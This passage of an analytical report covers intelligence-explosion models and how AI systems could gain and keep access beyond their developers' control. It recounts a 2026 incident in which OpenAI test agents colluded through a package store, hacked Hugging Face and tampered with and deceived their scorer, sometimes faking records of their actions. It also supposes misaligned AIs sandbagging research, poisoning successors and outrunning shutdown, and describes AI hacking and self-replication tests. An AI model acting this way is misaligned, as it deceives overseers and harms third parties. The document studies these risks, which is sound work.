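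### A program rewritten in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026), is an unusually detailed record of fast digital work. It describes translating the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another with the help of Claude. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI did it in 11 days with one engineer supervising, about 33 times faster. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but the new version is in public use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it inside an ordinary installation of Anthropic's coding tool.

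Most of that speed came from running many copies at once. At its busiest the project ran about 64 copies of Claude, which together wrote 690 million tokens. A single copy writing 60 tokens a second nonstop would have needed about 133 days to write that much, not counting time for running tests. The copies also interfered with each other: within two minutes of starting on the full program, some were using commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands.

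According to the hourly record, the copies added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of coding, counting lines they later rewrote. None of this code worked yet. They spent the other ten days or so fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes, and then failing tests for six kinds of computer. Much of that time went on more thinking, but some went on waiting. A slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, the machine ran out of space and crashed several times, and a single test could take more than a minute. If all 64 copies ran throughout, each wrote only about 11 tokens a second on average, a fraction of what current models can manage. They presumably spent the rest of the time reading code, waiting for the computer or idle.

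The task also suited AI very well. The copies had the old program to imitate, and an existing set of tests made more than a million checks on the new one. The copies did not have to discover anything about the outside world, and after a mistake they could simply try again. Even so, 19 known faults got through the tests, which the team had to fix afterwards. An AI acting against people would have no such set of tests for its plan as a whole, and might not get another attempt.

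Developing a drug is very different. Luuk estimates that making a new compound takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials take years and long-term observation takes decades. A trial that measures whether patients survive for two years takes at least two years, however many patients the doctors enrol. If people would need two years to design a drug and four years to test it, an AI that did all the design work instantly would shorten the project from six years to four.

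A misaligned AI would not need a regulator's approval, so it could skip much of what slows drug development. It would still need to know whether its invention worked. MIRI expects the AI to wait until it can strike decisively, and an AI that insists on near certainty has a strong reason to run the slow tests. An AI that skips them can act much sooner, but it risks a visible failure while people can still stop it.

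### When speed of thought decides the matter

Suppose a computer intrusion would take a skilled human team ten hours, with 1% of that time spent waiting. A system that thinks 50 times faster would need about 18 minutes, and one that thinks a thousand times faster would need less than seven. If the operators notice at once and need ten minutes to cut the power, they stop the slower system but not the faster one.

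Now suppose that a plan to build and equip a factory would take people two years, of which 20% is waiting. The slower system needs about 158 days and the faster one about 147. People who can respond within three months would stop either system, while those who need six months would be too late. Noticing the plan earlier would help them far more than facing a slower AI. A larger share of the plan may also be visible, because the AI's thinking takes almost no time and most of what remains is orders, deliveries and building work. But any company's construction is just as visible, and a useful AI would probably have a good explanation for its own.

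Speed of thought matters most for actions inside computers, such as copying files, moving money, searching software for flaws and changing tactics each time a defender blocks one. Even some of these can be slow. An AI can test an attack on its own copy of a program as often as it likes, but each attempt on somebody else's network may meet a delay or raise an alarm. Winning over a large number of people depends more on how many copies of itself the AI can run than on how fast it thinks, and developing a new physical technology depends more on how few experiments it needs. Faster thinking would speed up only part of AI research, since much of the work is writing code but the experiments can occupy large numbers of chips for weeks.

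## Whether AI can rapidly improve itself

AI research, unlike drug testing or factory building, can produce better researchers. If each improvement speeds up the next enough, the first superintelligence might arrive only months after the first AI that can replace AI researchers, and people would have only those months to prepare. A misaligned system might become more capable while its developers are still discussing what to do about it.

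### Self-modification is not needed

Self-modification means an AI changes its own code or weights. Automated AI research means AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, which are usually new ones. A model that plans experiments and writes the training code for its successor is doing automated AI research even if it cannot change its own weights.

AI companies are already giving their systems the job of building the next model, along with the computers to do it. This automated research does not require anyone to give a dangerous system the ability to rewrite itself, which sceptics doubt anyone would do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that staff at leading companies delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*,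 a September 2026 paper, accordingly treats the whole research organisation, which may still include people, as the thing that improves.

Self-modification would matter more to an AI that had escaped and could no longer count on its developers to train a successor. Such an AI would still need enough chips to retrain itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists several ways AI could improve AI, including adjusting a model's weights, changing the software through which it uses tools, and designing better chips. A software change can take effect almost immediately, but a new chip must first be manufactured. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

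Neither self-modification nor automated research guarantees rapid improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a large gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the time to the next, and that checking whether a change helped may require more resources.

### When progress accelerates

Economists model the loop with a formula for how research improves a technology. Let *A* be the level of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computation needed for the same result, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant,

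d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now let AI do all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so *E* is proportional to *A*, and

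growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the output of the workforce by 2<sup>λ</sup> and the difficulty of further progress by 2<sup>β</sup>. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1. This number *r* is the returns to research effort. (Ord uses the letter for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

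If *r* is 0.83, an estimate from the history of computer chess, and β is 1, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last.

| Time taken by | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.2 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 11.5 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40 months | 68 months |

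Progress continues when *r* is below 1. Even in the chess case, the software becomes about 500 times more efficient in under six years. But progress would slow down unless somebody added chips, and people would have more time to adapt.

Chan and colleagues' value for λ is surprisingly high. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1, because researchers who work at the same time tend to get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and *r* remains 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

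Acceleration would also concentrate much of the change at the end of the takeoff. Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, but if it were five years of software progress away at today's pace, the first case would cover that distance in about 18 months. The first year's worth of progress would take nearly ten months, and the last two years' worth would take less than two months. These figures suggest a takeoff lasting a year or two, which is longer than the days or weeks of a fast takeoff.

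Taken literally, the formula makes *A* infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Ord replies that such a model can still be useful if it closely fits the curve before that point. AI could improve enormously before reaching a limit.

### How good are the estimates?

Chan and colleagues took their values of *r* from the researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Their 90% ranges are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the remaining area. The last two ranges include values at which progress would slow down.

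The data are also indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in an area, which misses helpful work in neighbouring areas if the boundary is too narrow. AI companies were also rapidly increasing their use of computing power during the period covered, so some apparent software gains may have come from the extra chips, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the true *r* higher.

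The formula also assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on research tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

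In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to learn to do more tasks, each fast enough. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the AI workforce does not grow. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the lower of the two.

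Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The central figure is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, divided by that of research staff, 0.86. (These continuous rates correspond to growing about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year.) The return for capability is much higher at 3.45, but its range, from 0.60 to 8.22, also includes values below 1. Tadepalli derives this return from how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Whenever that time doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that still needed people.

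Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations use assumed ranges for noisy data. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. No run in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of runs in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result considerably.

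### Could more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Tadepalli's simulations leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Suppose a company had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips. The researchers might choose their experiments so well that progress became several times faster, or they might spend most of their time waiting to use the chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as AI labor, can replace another, such as chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion on a fixed number of chips is plausible if this elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress, even with an unlimited AI workforce. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved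 that people could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years, so they could see how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff. Their two ways of measuring the chips led to opposite conclusions:

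| What researchers need from the chips | Estimated elasticity | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A total amount of computing | 2.58 | Researchers can replace chips, so an explosion is possible |
| A number of experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 | Researchers cannot replace experiments, so chips block the loop |

The results differ because the leading models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even though a unit of computing became cheaper. More efficient software does not change the number of such experiments, because it helps the experiments and the leading model equally. An elasticity below zero is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

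Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If that is right, OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs.

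The practical question is whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones, though a method that works at a small scale may fail at a large one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give some teams more labour and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more of each would help.

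### How short can a generation get?

Ord argues that many models leave out the generation time, which is the time needed to complete one cycle of self-improvement. In an early example by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, AI systems that do research run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. This is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

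In practice, each generation of AI models probably takes some minimum time to develop. Chan and colleagues say that a large training run can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in their worked example takes only about two weeks. Developers could keep up that pace by repeatedly improving one model without retraining it from scratch, by making training much faster, or by fitting several doublings into each generation.

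A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not extremely fast growth. In one of Ord's examples, each generation increases a system's ability by the square of its current level. If each generation took three months, a system that started at 2 would reach 6, then 42, then 1,806 in nine months.

A fixed generation time helps people trying to keep control because they know how many chances they will have to test a new model before it starts building the next. A one-month minimum would allow at most twelve generations a year. But the models could differ greatly from one test to the next. Ord warns that such jumps would stop society from learning from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

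### Better at AI research, but at what else?

Self-improvement could also produce something less than a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broader ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI improves fastest where a computer can quickly check the result, as in much of programming and mathematics. Its ability to train models could therefore accelerate while its understanding of people or politics did not.

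A system that was superhuman only at AI research might not be able to persuade officials or predict how a government would respond. It might still be very good at breaking into computers, which takes similar skills to programming. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress, for example if the system discovered how to learn new tasks from very little data.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use.

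### How far the loop has got

Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. It published the totals but not the individual ratings. People still led about three-quarters of the work in August by this measure.

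Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the loop was to sustaining itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and set the following condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the number of index points that correspond to a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the return to research is 1, each new index point has to raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to reach the threshold. Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and models had gained 16 points since February 2025. That is about 9% per point, since 4<sup>1/16</sup> is about 1.09. This is below 15%, and the fourfold figure was probably too high, so the loop appeared to be well short of the threshold. But the gain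 per point had been rising.

The most detailed outside evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

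The doubling rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these explanations. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

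Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is causing the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented these models without help from AI. METR's judgement about the cause therefore matters more than the doubling, but most of the evidence for that judgement is secret.

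Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

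Cotra compares such a researcher to someone who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. On these figures, making research ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. The calculation assumes how much experiments and training runs limit the loop, so sceptics cannot use the result as evidence of that limit. Cotra argues that the gain could keep compounding, and that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

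### The forecasts

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all think that, unless people deliberately slow development, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

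Their methods mostly point to the next two years. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date in mid-to-late 2027, and extending staff reports of higher productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. But these methods share much of their evidence, especially the METR report, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, which shows that progress surprised them and that the model had been unreliable.

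Earlier forecasts were more cautious. An August 2025 METR study, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, asked whether effective compute, which combines the computing used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Their answers predate METR's findings at Anthropic, but even a large speed-up today may not last if ideas quickly become harder to find or if chips and data run short. Cunningham and colleagues also note that local opposition has already led developers to cancel data centres, which would slow the loop if it turns out to need more computing.

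The case for an intelligence explosion would become much stronger if research kept speeding up after AI had made the easiest improvements, while the supply of chips grew at its usual rate. If staff report ever larger productivity gains but the models improve no faster, something other than staff productivity is holding the research back.

### Would a misaligned AI want a successor?

An AI that builds a more capable successor risks losing control of it, just as the AI's developers risk losing control of the AI. If nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the right goals, a misaligned AI cannot assume that its successor will share its goals, so it might refuse to start an intelligence explosion.

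The AI could improve itself more safely by running the same weights with less compute, which would give it more copies with the same goals without creating a new mind. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains alone do not produce a lasting acceleration, because the tasks that the AI still cannot do limit overall progress. A cautious AI could still gain a large workforce this way, and perhaps enough power for its purposes.

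An AI might also decide to build a successor despite the risk that the successor won't share its goals. A weak AI has more reason to take this gamble than a strong one. If an AI has a 10% chance of achieving its goals alone, and a successor would have an 80% chance of achieving whatever goals it had, building the successor is better for the AI when the chance that they share goals is above 12.5%, since 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. An AI that already had a 70% chance alone would want to be about 88% sure that the successor shared its goals.

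The AI may not get to choose whether a successor exists, because its developers plan to build one anyway and can use another model if it refuses to help. It then has to compare a successor it has influenced with one it has not. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could corrupt every later system, and Chan and colleagues say that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

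An AI that did not trust its ability to do this might secretly do poor research instead. Progress would slow, giving its developers time they did not know they needed, and they might conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

The objection is therefore stronger against an intelligence explosion that one misaligned AI starts alone than against one that companies fund. Competing companies may keep building successors even if every AI involved would prefer them to stop.

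### Would people still be supervising the research?

People could stay involved in research even when AI is able to do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do without people from research that it actually does without them. A company could keep people in charge of the important decisions, though this would slow progress.

The amount of work would make this difficult. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. A model writes roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day, so

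10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The true figure could be ten times larger or smaller, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. If 2,000 people supervised 20 million AI researchers, each person would be responsible for 10,000 of them. The supervisors could read only a tiny sample of the work and would have to rely on other AI systems to check the rest. Chan and colleagues consider reliable supervision by AI an unsolved problem. They add that people who stop doing the research may lose the expertise needed to spot mistakes in it.

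Safety tests would also go out of date sooner. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month test would span two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The company might replace the tested model several times before the test ended. Testing each model before it could work on the next one would prevent this, but the tests would then limit how quickly AI could improve itself.

Supervision had not broken down by late 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so the warning may have been due before Anthropic recognised it.

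However fast an AI improved itself, the company running it could also stop the research by turning off the chips in its data centres. This would work as long as someone was willing to give the order and no copies of the AI were running elsewhere.

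## Whether AI systems can get and keep the access they would need

An AI needs access to other people's computers to get beyond the reach of its developer's off switch, and it would eventually need power stations and factories to do without any human help. Users and companies give AI systems some access, and a system may take more without permission, keep it after defenders respond, and extend it to physical things such as laboratories and weapons. By December 2026 there was strong evidence that people give AI systems wide access and that the systems can take more. There was much less evidence that they can keep that access, and hardly any that they could run the physical equipment they depend on.

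### What companies already hand over

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write. In the research environment described in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, those tools include a command line, a programming language, a browser and a way to install software. According to company statements that Chan and colleagues collected, OpenAI uses agents to train, evaluate and secure its future models, and Google uses AI to some degree in almost all work that involves writing code or configuring systems. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

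AI companies adopt their own products early, so these figures are weak evidence about hospitals or banks. But the companies that would matter most to an AI trying to escape are those that hold its weights and run its chips. If it helps to secure the next model, it is already working on the defences meant to contain that model.

Companies give each AI agent the tools for its task, and their other systems are supposed to stay out of its reach. In an incident in the summer of 2026, agents that started with limited access got well beyond it.

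### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in environments cut off from the internet and from one another, and OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents could install software from an internal package store using a shared password OpenAI had given them.

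Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in the package store. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

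The agents got into Hugging Face's systems with user credentials they found exposed on the internet, then used flaws in those systems to gain more access. They ran their own commands on 41 of the units that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its internal network and messaging system. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one unit to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They also used an account at another online service and a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

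OpenAI's report gives the sequence in detail:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in the package store. |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After the agents overload the store, responders find that they had gained administrator control of it, and take it offline. |
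| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A fresh alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that drove the attack. |

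OpenAI found out 12 days after the agents returned to the internet, and a week after the attack had ended. The victim was only partly responsible for ending it, because a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators do not know, including those of every central coordinator they had identified.

The monitoring tool raised its alert one day after agents first took administrator control of the package store, but people took more than three weeks to make the right decision. They looked into the alert, connected it to the test and let the test continue. They did act on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

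### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Most of the agents' joint work went into deceiving or tampering with the scorer, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

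This is poor evidence that AI systems seek power, because the agents took access as a means of getting a passing score. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained faked records of the agents' own actions, but wherever an agent gave a reason for the tampering, it was trying to fool the scorer, not people. Still, this is the behaviour one would expect from the general argument about power-seeking, which holds that a system will gather access because access helps with some other goal. There is now at least one real case of AI systems taking access from a working company, which bears on the sceptics' objection that advocates merely assume access.

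The agents' cooperation may matter as much as their hacking. Karnofsky had to assume that many copies would work together against people. Here, agents that were supposed to be isolated divided up the work, appointed recruiters and persuaded some agents to ruin their own chances to benefit the rest. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when it began joined anyway. However, the agents all had much the same aim, and many shared the same weights, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

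The inquiry had limits. OpenAI set its scope, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not question the main model involved. Their remit did not include whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026), Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep blames OpenAI, saying that humans rented the servers, lowered the guardrails and kept going after the warning signs. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Both points make the incident weaker evidence about AI under normal supervision. But a developer has to run a new model to learn what it can do, and tests with safeguards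 off reveal the most. A misaligned superintelligence might well have its first opportunity in such a test.

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic had reported agents that escaped closed test environments to cheat on tasks. None of these incidents is known to have involved an AI trying to stay free of its developers permanently.

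### A better-defended network

The agents at Hugging Face had help from credentials that careless users had left in public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested how models do without such help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

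The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models took control of the protected part of the network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months designing and building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

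The conditions favoured the attackers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection software, but no security team and no AI defender to respond to an alarm.
- A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
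- One of the standard Windows defences was off, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike that of most organisations.

The absence of defenders matters most here, because it removes the contest between the AI's pace and people's response time. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Suppose that a security team had been watching and had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour:

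| Run | Time taken | Chance that the team notices before the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 89% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 24% |

The 5% is invented, but the pattern would hold for any fixed hourly chance of discovery, because a faster attacker spends less time exposed. If the risk depended instead on the number of suspicious actions, speed wouldn't reduce it. An AI that performs the same thousand actions in a third of the time sets off just as many alarms, and they might be more noticeable.

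Results are more mixed in tests on real products. The security company Irregular has models attack real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Some targets were therefore still beyond these models in autumn 2026, though that may not last long given the progress of the preceding months.

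### Keeping access once defenders respond

To escape human control, an AI intruder has to hide from defenders, outlast their clean-up or get back in after they evict it. Tests provide little evidence about whether AI systems can do this. The ranges AISI used earlier in 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had no one to respond either.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that defenders can cut off AI agents' access, but also that agents can regain it. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over the next day it blocked the weaknesses it knew about. By 8 July new agents had found another weakness and another way to pass messages. On 19 July agents running a different model came across a key that the earlier ones had left in storage and used it to become administrators again.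 No single agent had to keep running, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it regained control fairly quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They shut down the family of models by 23 July, apart from one little-used version that they found and stopped on 29 July. The agents could not prevent any of this because they were running on OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face also shut the agents out, and the investigators saw no sign that they got back in during the period studied.

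These agents were very noisy intruders because they overloaded the system they depended on and weren't trying to avoid human attention. A misaligned superintelligence that was hiding would be far harder to find, and nine days would be a long time to leave even one copy running. But OpenAI's defenders made mistakes they could avoid next time. Stopping the test on 27 June would have required no new technology.

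Defences elsewhere are uneven, as tests with human intruders show. The American cybersecurity agency CISA sent teams to test two organisations that run critical infrastructure, and the teams gained far-reaching control of both networks. Only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are a tiny sample, but an AI looking for somewhere to hide could choose an organisation that fails to detect intrusions.

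Defenders will have AI too. Chan and colleagues think that defence might keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, because both can move at the speed of AI. OpenAI has since used its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Defending with AI works only if the models are capable enough and not misaligned, and if someone installs the fixes.

### Surviving outside the developer's computers

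An AI that has left its developer's machines needs computers to run on and a way to replace those it loses. It could try to copy itself onto new computers without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests of this at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A small model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The more capable GLM-5.2 completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

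Critics reply that this does not show self-replication. The experiments were simplified and the model in control ran somewhere else, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The researchers had also removed some security steps, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The critics are right that nobody has shown an AI running independently on other people's devices. The results are better evidence that the separate abilities exist than that they already work together against real defences.

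Zhou and Freeman think that such a replicator would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central place to switch it off, but that it might need days to double its numbers. If it doubled every three days, one copy could become a million in two months:

2<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1,000,000, and 20 × 3 days = 60 days

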